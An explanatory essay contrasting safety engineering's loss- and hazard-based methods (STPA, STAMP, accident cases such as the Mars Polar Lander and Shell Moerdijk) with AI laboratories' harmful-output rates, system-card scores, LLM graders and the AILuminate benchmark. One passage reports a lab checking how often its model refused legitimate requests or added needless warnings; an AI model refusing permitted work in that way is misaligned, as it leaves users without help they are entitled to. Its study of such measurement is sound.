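# Defining AI safety by losses and hazardous states or by harmful model outputs

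## Two meanings of a safe AI system

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm. People who work on it use the word "safe" in two ways. Safety engineers call a system safe to the extent that it does not lead to losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as death, injury, damaged property or leaked private information. AI laboratories, and the groups that test their products, have mostly started from what the AI writes or does, and they call a model safe to the extent that it does not produce responses that a written policy forbids.

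A chatbot can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in the other. Suppose a clinic's website has a chatbot that answers patients' questions and passes urgent messages to a nurse. Testers send it thousands of requests for weapon recipes, hate speech and encouragement to self-harm, and it refuses them all. On a Saturday, a patient describes chest pain. The chatbot replies that a nurse will call soon and puts the message in an inbox that nobody opens until Monday. The patient comes to harm, although nothing in the exchange breaks a content policy. At another clinic, a chatbot breaks the policy when it writes bomb instructions for a tester, but a filter deletes the text before anyone reads it and nobody is hurt.

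### The model and the system around it

Such a chatbot is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text should come next. The user's message is the prompt and the model's response is the output. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a patient database, so that it can act as well as write. A model that works through tasks using tools is called an agent, and its output may be a command that cancels an appointment or changes a medical record.

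The clinic's patients use a service that contains the model, the clinic's instructions to it, a filter, a website, an inbox, a nurse, and the rota that sets when the nurse reads the inbox. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a system as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. The handbook teaches STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding how a system could cause losses. In STPA, the analyst chooses the system boundary, and the most useful boundary includes everything the designers have some control over. Here, that boundary includes the rota but not the patient's heart condition.

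AI testers usually define the system more narrowly. One example is AILuminate, a standard chatbot test from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, testers can apply it to "bare models" or to AI systems that include moderation filters and other guardrails. "System" here means the chatbot and the software that screens it, so the test does not cover the nurse or the inbox. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tells readers to treat its results as measurements for specific categories and uses, and adds that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

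Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety broadly in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". By "use" he means the algorithm in its setting, which includes other software, hardware, the physical surroundings, the people involved, and social conditions, such as a hospital that relies on technology because it is short of staff. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists two deficiencies of red teaming for generative AI, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses: it concentrates on the model instead of the system, and it lacks a connection to real-world harm.

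### Reliability and safety

A component is reliable when it keeps doing what its specification requires. Reliable components are often nearly enough to make a simple machine safe, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who developed much of the theory behind STPA, has argued for decades that they are not enough for a complex system. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) illustrates this with an accident at a chemical reactor in England.

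A computer in this plant controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that carried away the heat. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

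Every component in this sequence worked as specified. Leveson adds that engineers who had foreseen the sequence would have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve. They would have had no reason to calculate the sequence's probability.

Leveson and Thomas describe other similar cases. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and they produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but it also disabled cars being carried on the state's ferries, which could not unload until tow trucks arrived. Nobody was hurt, but the ferry service stopped, and STPA counts a system's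 failure to serve its purpose as a loss.

Components can also fail without causing an accident, and making a part more reliable sometimes even adds danger. Leveson gives the example of a tank built to withstand much more than its working pressure. The tank is less likely to burst, but if it does, it can bring new risks of explosion or chemical reaction.

The two clinics fit this pattern. The chatbot that passed on the message about chest pain worked as specified, while the one that wrote bomb instructions failed without consequence. A harmful-output rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives a forbidden response, is therefore closer to a reliability figure than a safety figure. It measures how often one component departs from its specification, the content policy.

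The figure can still be useful. Leveson reports that commercial aviation and nuclear power have relied heavily on component reliability, with good results in aviation, because basic designs in both industries change slowly and engineers can learn from past accidents. When airlines introduced computerised flight controls and cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose. Language models change far faster than airliners, which weakens the case for relying on component reliability as aviation did. But some forbidden outputs can lead to harm with little else going wrong, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user to end their life.

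Language models also differ from the software in Leveson's examples. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. Developers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line, and Habli describes a gap between what people want from such a model and any specification precise enough to test. So a chatbot can contribute to an accident by doing what its developers intended, as the reactor's computer did, or by doing something nobody intended.

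### Safety as an emergent property

Safety engineers explain these accidents by calling safety an emergent property, one that arises from the way components interact and that no component has by itself. JPT's *Engineering Safer World*, an article for petroleum engineers, illustrates this with ants. A single ant in the wild wanders about and dies, but a few thousand together build nests, find food and divide the work, which no one could predict by studying single ants.

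Weight is the opposite case. An engineer who wants to know the weight of a large machine can weigh its parts and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which this approach works:

- each part operates independently of the others
- each part acts the same when examined alone as it does inside the whole
- there are no feedback loops or other indirect effects
- the engineer can examine interactions two parts at a time and then combine the results.

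Weight meets these conditions, but safety in a system of software and people usually does not. A flight simulator at the University of Graz shows how the second condition can fail. Its rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in the certified aircraft. They broke because the simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and for longer. Testing the pedals alone would not have revealed this cause, and fitting stronger pedals would have hidden it.

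The safety of a chatbot's reply depends on its surroundings in the same way. "A nurse will call you soon" is a good answer if a nurse is on duty but a dangerous one if nobody checks the inbox over the weekend. AILuminate tests one prompt and one response at a time, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out dangers that build up over a longer conversation or through repeated use. Even a test of long conversations would miss the problem with the inbox, because nothing in the conversation shows whether anyone is checking it.

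### Three meanings of "hazard"

Both groups say they look for hazards, but they mean different things by the word. General safety standards use it very broadly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment.

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. A toxic gas release from a plant is a hazard even if the wind carries the gas away from the town.

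In AILuminate, a hazard is a category of content. The benchmark's twelve categories include violent crimes, hate, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law. MLCommons says these hazards arise directly from the content of the machine's response.

At the clinic, an STPA analyst and an AILuminate tester could both list privacy as a hazard and wrongly believe that they had checked the same thing. The tester's entry stands for a set of prompts that try to draw out responses that violate someone's privacy. The analyst's entry might resemble one from a training exercise at the STAMP Workshop (2026), a meeting of STPA users, where the hazard was that an online service "delivers data to unauthorized entities". If the booking software sends an ordinary appointment reminder to the wrong patient, the analyst has found a hazard, but the tester has nothing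 to record. If the chatbot helps someone work out a stranger's home address, the tester records a violation, but the analyst's list may not cover this unless the clinic named harm to strangers as a loss.

The standards' broad definition does not settle which meaning is right, since a forbidden paragraph and an unread inbox are both potential sources of harm. MLCommons has some precedent for naming its hazards after kinds of harm, because Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the electrical industry's official vocabulary, allows names such as "electric shock hazard" and "toxic hazard". There is also precedent for treating words as hazards. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide for makers of medical devices, notes that the standard ISO 14971 lists incorrect information among its examples of hazards, and that this often confuses manufacturers because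 information cannot injure anyone directly.

Not all safety engineers follow STPA's usage either. Habli's example of a hazard is an AI that misreads a "slow down" road sign in fog. An STPA analyst would list the misreading as a possible cause and reserve "hazard" for the state of the vehicle, such as being too close to an obstacle.

The word "safe" causes similar problems. ISO and IEC advise writers to avoid it where they can and name the objective instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". A laboratory that followed this advice would state which requests its chatbot refuses instead of calling the chatbot safe.

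### Where the two approaches came from

Safety engineering in Leveson's sense grew out of military accidents in the United States after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1966 the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. The usual explanation was pilot error, though many flight engineers doubted it. Pilot error could not explain accidents with the ballistic missiles that followed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of the model entering service. In one case, a missile fell the last five feet as a crew lowered it into the silo, because the elevator's designers had chosen its counterweights for lifting a fuelled missile to the surface and had not considered that a crew might need to bring one back down.

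On these early projects, each designer had been responsible for the safety of their own part, and problems between the parts went unnoticed until it was too late. The older practice of flying, waiting for an accident and then fixing its cause was also unacceptable for nuclear weapons. The Air Force issued its first system safety specification in 1962, and NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Chemical companies came to safety through their insurers, and their term "loss prevention" originally referred to financial losses. STPA came much later. In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, Rising and Leveson (2018) explain that it was needed because the causes of rocket accidents had changed: engineers had learned to prevent most electrical and mechanical failures, and software and interactions between components now played a larger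 part.

The other approach has its roots in content moderation, which judges very large numbers of short texts against a set of rules. Developers still use moderation data to help build guard models, which are programs that check a chatbot's prompts and responses. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small guard models on 19 public datasets and kept five others for testing. One of the 19 was a 2018 collection of toxic online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Another was a 2022 dataset from the AI company Anthropic, created for training chat assistants, in which people marked the more harmful of two chatbot replies. The researchers labeled the training texts with Llama Guard 3, a larger guard model, using categories adapted from AILuminate's twelve hazards. Their classifier returns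 "safe" when a text falls into none of the categories, without any information about who will read the text or what they will do next.

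## Losses, hazards and causal scenarios in safety engineering

Analysts who use STPA start from losses and work back to the conditions and decisions that could cause them, whereas a guard model starts from a piece of text. STPA applies a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to a particular system. Nancy Leveson set out STAMP, a set of assumptions about why losses happen, in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*.

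### From failure to control

Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events, in which each failure leads directly to the next. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with an exploding tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under the operating pressure, and fragments injure workers or damage equipment. Engineers can prevent the explosion by breaking the chain at any link, for example by keeping moisture out or making the walls thicker. If they know the probability of each event, they can also combine these to estimate the probability of an explosion.

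Leveson (2004) accepts that these models work well when physical components fail, but objects to using them for software and people. Combining probabilities only makes sense if each event follows a statistical pattern, and Leveson and Thomas argue that software and human operators do not meet this condition. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction*, a set of training slides, that a chain of failures does not explain why a person acted as they did. The chain also runs in one direction, so it cannot show an effect acting back on its cause.

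STAMP explains accidents in terms of control instead of a chain of events. A system stays safe as long as its controls keep its behaviour within limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a deep-water well must not exceed a safe level. Losses happen when the controls are too weak to enforce a constraint, whether or not any component has failed.

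If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon. They could collide even if every engine, radio and pilot were working normally. No airline can prevent such collisions alone, so air traffic control manages the whole airspace and keeps the aircraft apart.

Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly. A mechanical interlock that stops a door from opening is a control, and so are maintenance procedures, government regulation, insurance, the courts, and a company's culture. Component failures still matter under STAMP, because a good design has to control their effects too, perhaps with a backup pump. Leveson and Thomas therefore regard the chain of failures as a special case of their theory.

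The change also affects the definition of risk. Engineers usually define it by the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences, while Leveson's 2026 paper defines it by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints". Two aircraft battery malfunctions in 2013 show the difference. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell in this type of lithium-ion battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but the two malfunctions happened within two weeks. The aircraft had a system that cleared smoke by moving valves in the cooling ducts. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move.

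The risk was tiny according to the manufacturer's probability estimate. An engineer who assessed the risk by examining the controls would have checked whether the smoke system could work during a battery malfunction and found that it could not. That finding would not have depended on how often the batteries malfunctioned.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA has four steps. Analysts define what they want to prevent, model how the system is controlled, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause them. They often return to an earlier step when they find something new in a later one.

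In the first step, stakeholders such as a system's users, operators, producers and customers say what they value, and the analysts turn each value into a loss. An airline's list might include loss of life or injury, damage to an aircraft, failure to complete a flight, and loss of customer satisfaction. The list does not name components or causes, so it excludes "brake failure" and "human error", which are ways a loss might come about.

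Next come the hazards, the states of the whole system that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas write each one in a standard form:

hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses

In the main example of a hazard, the system is "aircraft" and the unsafe condition is that they "violate minimum separation standards in flight". Reference numbers link the hazard to the airline's four losses, so a reader can trace any later result back to something a stakeholder wanted to protect.

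A hazard has to meet three criteria:

- It is a state or condition of the system, and not a cause inside one component or a state of the environment.
- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- It is something that the designers want to prevent.

Two aircraft flying too close together meet all three criteria for a hazard. Their distance from each other is a state of the system, they will collide if circumstances are bad enough, and no airline needs them to be so close. Flying can lead to a crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because preventing flight would defeat the purpose of building aircraft. Bad weather is not a hazard either, because designers cannot change it. The hazard is an aircraft suffering the effects of bad weather, which designers can prevent by routing the aircraft around a storm or building it to withstand one.

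Safety engineers distinguish hazards from losses so that they can focus on what designers can change. The engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, and may not control how close the nearest city is, but they can control a release of radioactive material. If they counted only deaths, a release that the wind carried out to sea would look like a success. They therefore count the release itself as a hazard and try to prevent it whatever the weather.

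Leveson and Thomas also warn analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard. The list of hazards is supposed to define what unsafe flight is, so an entry such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular. They report that analysts who wrote entries like this struggled with the later steps and missed important cases. An entry such as "aircraft is too close to other aircraft" describes a specific condition that analysts can use in the next step.

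The list of hazards should be short, usually no more than seven to ten. A longer list is harder to review, and its detail makes gaps harder to see. Analysts who need more detail can divide a hazard afterwards. For example, they can divide the hazard of an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground into slowing down too little after landing, accelerating too much while taxiing, and turning too little to follow the taxiway.

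The analysts finish the first step by restating each hazard as a safety constraint. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". They can add a second constraint in case the first fails, such as requiring that if two aircraft do come too close, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. Neither constraint includes a method for meeting it. Leveson and Thomas advise against specifying a solution, such as a collision-avoidance device, this early because doing so can hide better ones.

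### Control loops and process models

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback about what has happened. The controller may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

A controller uses feedback to update its process model, which is its representation of the system's current state, and chooses its next action based on that model. A pilot's process model is a mental picture of what the aircraft is doing. For software, it may be a few stored values, such as whether the aircraft is on the ground. Many accidents begin when the process model stops matching reality. The controller then takes an action that would be right if the model were correct but is dangerous in the real situation.

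Large systems contain many of these loops, one above another. In Leveson and Thomas's diagram for aviation, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the physical equipment. Downward arrows represent control actions, and upward arrows represent feedback. The diagram shows who has authority, but authority does not guarantee obedience, since pilots can refuse an instruction from air traffic control if following it would endanger the flight.

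Analysts can also use the diagram to work out what information each controller needs. Leveson and Thomas demonstrate this with an aircraft's brakes. After landing, the aircraft must slow down quickly without skidding, so the designers make a computer, the brake control unit, responsible for pulsing the brakes during a skid. To detect a skid, the unit needs feedback such as the speed of the wheels. The crew must switch the unit off if it malfunctions, so they need an indication of its faults. If a controller in the diagram has a responsibility but lacks the feedback it needs, the designers have found a flaw before considering any failures.

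Thomas takes a more general rule from the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby, which is that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. At the clinic with the unread inbox, the nurse had the goal of helping patients and could call an ambulance, but had no way to find out on a Saturday that someone had chest pain.

### Unsafe control actions

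The third step is to search the diagram for control actions that could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". They list four ways this can happen, shown here with the automatic brakes.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The unit sends no brake command after landing, although the crew has armed it |
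| The controller takes it | The unit sends a brake command during a normal takeoff |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The unit sends the brake command too long after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The unit stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

An action can also be unsafe because of its amount or direction. The unit might brake too gently after landing, or brake harder on one side and turn the aircraft off course.

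Every unsafe control action listed in STPA must include its context, because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. An aircraft needs to brake after landing, for example, but braking during takeoff can cause a crash. If a command were dangerous in every situation, engineers would leave it out of the design. An unsafe control action is the closest thing in STPA to a harmful output, since both describe something that one part of the system does, but the STPA entry always includes the situation.

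Analysts using STPA include an unsafe control action even when the system has a safeguard against it. For example, they include an automatic braking unit's failure to brake even though pilots can brake by hand. Leveson and Thomas point out that the manual brakes might not work or might not be enough in the circumstances, and that nobody would deliberately design a unit that failed to brake. They call STPA a worst-case method, meaning that analysts do not debate whether the pilots would probably recover in time.

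Analysts examine people's actions in the same way. For example, the crew can switch off the brake control unit. It is unsafe for them to leave it on when the brakes are behaving abnormally, or to switch it off when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs protection against skidding. As with hazards, analysts then turn each unsafe case into a constraint, such as "the unit must not brake during a normal takeoff".

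### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which describe what could lead a controller to take an unsafe action, or what could prevent the system from carrying out a safe one properly.

Suppose an aircraft has landed with its automatic brakes armed, but the brake control unit does not apply them. The unit's process model may still represent the aircraft as airborne because no touchdown signal has arrived. The analysts must then explain the missing signal. Perhaps the wheels are sliding over a wet runway and turning too slowly, a crosswind has produced conflicting indications, or the software that filters the wheel-speed data has delayed the signal. A broken sensor could also be the cause, but the other explanations involve no broken parts.

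A Tupolev aircraft landing in Moscow in 2012 had an accident of this kind. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, so its thrust reversers, which use engine power to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and, with little runway left, quickly raised the engine power. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The automation had no indication of a landing, and the pilots thought the reversers were about to slow the aircraft, so both had the wrong process model.

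Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake at this stage is to list separate causes, such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power", instead of writing a scenario. Such a list hides how several ordinary conditions can combine. The Moscow accident required a soft landing, a crosswind, a short stretch of remaining runway and a reasonable expectation by the pilots.

### The Mars Polar Lander

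The loss of the Mars Polar Lander can be described as a failure in a single control loop. In Thomas's account, the computer that ran the engines was the controller, and sensors in the footpads supplied its feedback. The legs vibrated within their design limits, and the sensors signalled the vibration, as their specification required. The signal gave the computer a false process model, in which the craft was on the ground. The computer then issued the unsafe command to shut down the engines in mid-air, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour.

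The engineers knew that unfolding the legs would produce false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that point in the descent. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The danger came from the combination of decisions that each made sense to the people responsible for them.

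In his slides on the fourth step, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, describes a newer way of searching for scenarios. It divides the causes of an unsafe action into four classes according to where in the loop the trouble starts. For the lander, the unsafe action is shutting down the engines in the air, and the classes are as follows:

- The feedback correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts down the engines anyway.
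- The feedback does not show that the lander is in the air.
- The computer sends no shutdown command, but the engines receive one from somewhere else, or receive an old command late.
- The engines receive no shutdown command but stop anyway, as they would if they ran out of fuel.

Thomas then looks for explanations in each class, both those that involve a failure and those that do not. If the footpad sensors report a landing while the craft is in the air, and the sensors are not broken, something must be shaking them. To an engineer who knows the spacecraft, the unfolding of the legs is an obvious thing that might do so, as are the forces from the parachute. Possible remedies include ignoring very short signals, ignoring all touchdown signals until later in the descent, and using a sensor that does not rely on vibration.

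Engineers can also derive a useful rule from the case in which the feedback is correct, which is that the software must not shut down the engines unless the landing signal is active. A brief signal that had already ended would not be enough. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this rule, and the safety assessment missed the omission because it relied on methods for finding failures. One was fault tree analysis, in which engineers work back from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Neither the sensors nor the software had failed, so there was no failure for such a method to find.

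Thomas built this example for teaching, and he already knew how the mission had ended. The example shows clearly how the accident fits into STAMP, but it is weaker evidence that analysts working before the launch would have thought of the legs.

### Shell Moerdijk

Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* analyzes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies STAMP to past accidents. Investigators who use it draw a control structure, as in STPA, and work out why each controller failed to prevent the loss.

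Leveson's 2026 paper summarises what happened. Workers had briefly stopped the plant to replace the catalyst, pellets that speed up the chemical reaction. To restart the plant, they warmed the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and produced gas, which raised the pressure. The level of liquid in a connected vessel then rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The closure was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The operators kept heating the reactors, the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and a reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people who were working opposite the unit.

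No physical safety device failed until the vessels burst. The automatic system kept liquid out of the flare, as designed. But the reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots where the reaction was running away. Three valves could have contained the release, but they could not be operated remotely, and the fire kept workers from reaching them straight away.

The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, did not respond to alarms, and did not use the manual switches that would have stopped the process. An investigator looking for failures might stop there, but Leveson examines what the operators knew. Nobody had trained them to start up this plant, and the engineers had set up its automatic controls for normal running, so the operators got little help when they needed it most. They expected alarms and pressure changes during a startup. Their displays did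 not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming up too slowly. Above all, they and the plant's designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

That belief had once been correct. Scientists had shown that the original catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Managers also had other chances to notice the problem. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*, which summarises the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, reports that a runaway reaction had occurred at Moerdijk in 1999, after Shell had repeatedly said that this could not happen in that reactor. The 1999 reaction did not lead to a fundamental review. The Board also found that Shell had not learned enough from a 2010 incident at a plant it partly owned in Nanhai, China.

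The managers relied on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the training or information to do so. They let operators without the necessary experience write the startup instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. The instructions left out the flow of nitrogen because everyone assumed that it was not critical. The managers also assigned people to the startup who lacked the qualifications that the site's own safety report required.

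Dutch government regulators oversaw Shell's managers. The regulators were short of resources and expected companies that ran dangerous plants to find their own shortcomings. At annual inspections, they checked that Shell had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. They tolerated some behaviour that they could have treated as violations, and they did not notice, or did not react, when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

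This wider view also lets a company learn lessons from the accident that apply to other plants. Retesting materials whenever their composition changes would help at many plants, while a better outlet to the flare would help at only one. Leveson argues that correcting systemic causes, such as the lack of retesting, prevents more losses than correcting the particular events. She suggests that Shell could have monitored the assumption that the catalyst was harmless, so that any change in its composition would have served as an early warning.

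Leveson's account depends on the Board's report. She praises the report for going beyond a list of failures, but it leaves some decisions unexplained, such as why the designers did not include an emergency stop for the startup. She had to infer some of the managers' reasons, and she writes that investigators who had taken a control view from the start could have asked the managers directly.

The accident also raises a difficulty for STPA. Analysts at Moerdijk would probably have shared the general belief that the catalyst was harmless. They could still have listed "operator adds heat when the reactor is already too hot" as an unsafe control action, because this doesn't require knowing what makes the reactor hot. They could also have noticed that the operators had no display for the rate of heating. But someone would then have had to pay for new sensors and displays to guard against an event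 that the whole company considered impossible.

### Probability, completeness and priorities

A manager facing that decision would want to know how likely the event was, but STPA does not provide a probability. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that early in a project, when changes are cheapest, nobody knows the details on which a probability would depend. For systems that contain a lot of software, the probability may still be unknown after the design is finished. They have seen people on real projects dismiss hazards as "marginal" or extremely unlikely even though reasonable scenarios led to them, and they cite psychological research showing that people are very bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events.

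Aviation engineers sometimes put probabilities into their requirements. One standard gives the example that total loss of wheel braking during landing or an abandoned takeoff should occur on fewer than five in ten million flights. Leveson and Thomas think such targets may have been reasonable when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure rates. They say engineers cannot show that an aircraft meets the target now that software runs the brakes.

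The criticism that probability estimates give false precision is convincing, but scenarios are harder to prioritize without them. A clinic that has identified fifty scenarios and can afford to address ten has to choose among them, and a worst-case analysis treats a scenario that needs one mistake much like one that needs five coincidences. Defining risk by the power of the controls does not solve this problem, because Leveson's paper gives no unit for measuring that power. An engineer can say that a reactor with more temperature sensors is under better control, but not how many explosions the extra sensors will prevent.

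Analysts also cannot prove that they have found every scenario. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that no other type exists, but analysts can still miss unsafe control actions within each type if they overlook a context or leave a control action out of their diagram. Thomas's diagram of possible causes carries a note that it "is not intended to be complete".

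Thomas lists fourteen applications of his newer procedure for finding scenarios, in fields that include aircraft, cars, nuclear power and online software, and reports that every one revealed critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is a good result for the procedure, though it comes from its developer. It also suggests that a finished analysis may still have gaps that a better procedure would reveal. Thomas thinks the new structure could make it possible to prove mathematically how complete a set of scenarios is, but he presents this only as a possibility. Leveson's strongest evidence for STPA is a comparison with HAZOP at a fertiliser plant, in which STPA found more than the older method but was not shown to find everything.

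STPA also has no scale for comparing losses. Analysts can trace every result back to a loss, so they can rank the results once somebody has ranked the losses. Leveson and Thomas leave that ranking to the stakeholders, and say that managers, regulators or customers may decide which losses to include, a choice that can be disputed. Their example list includes both loss of life and loss of customer satisfaction. Analysts apply the same procedure to both, and only the stakeholders' ranking puts loss of life first.

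## Harmful outputs as the laboratories' unit of safety

AI laboratories also begin by listing what to prevent, but they list kinds of text and action instead of losses. They handle catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, partly by measuring what a model can do. For most other risks, they count harmful outputs.

### Safety scores in system cards

Laboratories usually publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested the model and what they found. The chapter on model safety in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with tests of "safe completions". The main score is the safe completion rate, the share of responses in which the model wrote or did nothing that OpenAI's safety policies disallow.

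OpenAI based the test conversations on difficult examples from real use of its products. Recent models did so well on its standard tests that the scores left little room to show progress, so it looked for cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a low score does not mean that the model often misbehaves in ordinary use.

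OpenAI also runs these tests without the other safeguards in its products, such as the classifiers that screen for harmful content, because it wants the model to meet its standard without them. The safe completion rate therefore measures the model alone, and ChatGPT users may be better protected than the score suggests.

By this measure, Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked how often Astra refused legitimate requests or added needless warnings. This check matters because a model could reach a perfect safe completion rate by refusing everything. Astra improved on Sol in both respects.

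Anthropic uses the word "harmlessness" for similar tests. The "Safeguards and harmlessness" section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers requests that touch on the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Anthropic reports mixed results compared with the previous Mythos model.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a paper on training "a helpful and harmless assistant", in which people judged the assistant's replies. They published another that year, subtitled "Harmlessness from AI Feedback", in which a model did much of the judging. In both papers "harmless" described a reply that the judge found acceptable, and nobody followed up on what users did with it.

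### From a policy to a percentage

Laboratories and benchmark designers differ in the details, but most of them follow the same procedure:

1. They write a content policy that describes what a model may and may not produce.
2. They divide the policy into categories, such as hate, privacy and self-harm.
3. They write or collect test prompts for each category.
4. They send the prompts to the model and record its responses.
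5. A grader, usually another language model, labels each response as acceptable or harmful.
6. They work out the share of harmful responses.

The last step uses a simple formula:

harmful-output rate = harmful outputs ÷ prompts tested

If a model gives 40 harmful responses to 2,000 prompts, its harmful response rate is 2%, and the remaining 98% is its safe completion rate. Some testers collect several responses to each prompt, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and divide the number of harmful responses by the total number of responses.

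The meaning of the percentage depends largely on the grader's instructions. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for three kinds of grader. The simplest receives the user's message and the model's response and must reply "safe" or "unsafe", with no definition of either word. The second also receives the policy for the relevant category. The third receives a rubric for that prompt, which lists the harms a response might contain and the exceptions the grader must allow, such as a refusal or general legal knowledge.

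These graders judge a response and the conversation that led to it, without information about who the user is, what the user already knows, whether a filter would have stopped the response, or what happened afterwards.

Li and colleagues compared the graders with three human experts on 236 responses, taking the experts' majority view as correct. The best grader with a rubric agreed with the experts on 95.3% of the responses. The same model agreed on 87.3% with only the simple instruction, and on 86.9% with the category's policy. MD-Judge, a specialised safety classifier, agreed on 69.1%. A laboratory could therefore change a model's measured harmful-output rate considerably by changing only the grader.

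The experts agreed unanimously on almost 98% of the responses before discussing any of them, which suggests that careful people can apply a written policy consistently. But they all used the same policy, so their agreement is no evidence that it defines harmful responses correctly.

Even the best grader disagreed with the experts on 11 of the 236 responses, or 4.7%. Some models in the study had harmful-output rates of about 3% on the easier prompts. Grading errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but they could still account for much of a rate this low.

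### AILuminate

MLCommons designed AILuminate so that an outside body could apply one procedure to many companies' chatbots. Version 1.0 has twelve categories, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues list in full. Five of them concern crimes and weapons:

- violent crimes
- nonviolent crimes, such as fraud
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- weapons that could kill many people indiscriminately.

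The other seven are suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice, and sexual content. Several of these would be unusual in an airline's or a chemical plant's list of losses. A response that copies a protected text, for example, may cost the text's author money, but it endangers nobody's life. The categories are not ranked, so weapons and copyright have equal standing.

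MLCommons publishes some of the test prompts and keeps others private, so that developers cannot simply train their models to pass. Several programs classify each response, and the benchmark combines their results to reduce the effect of any one program's mistakes.

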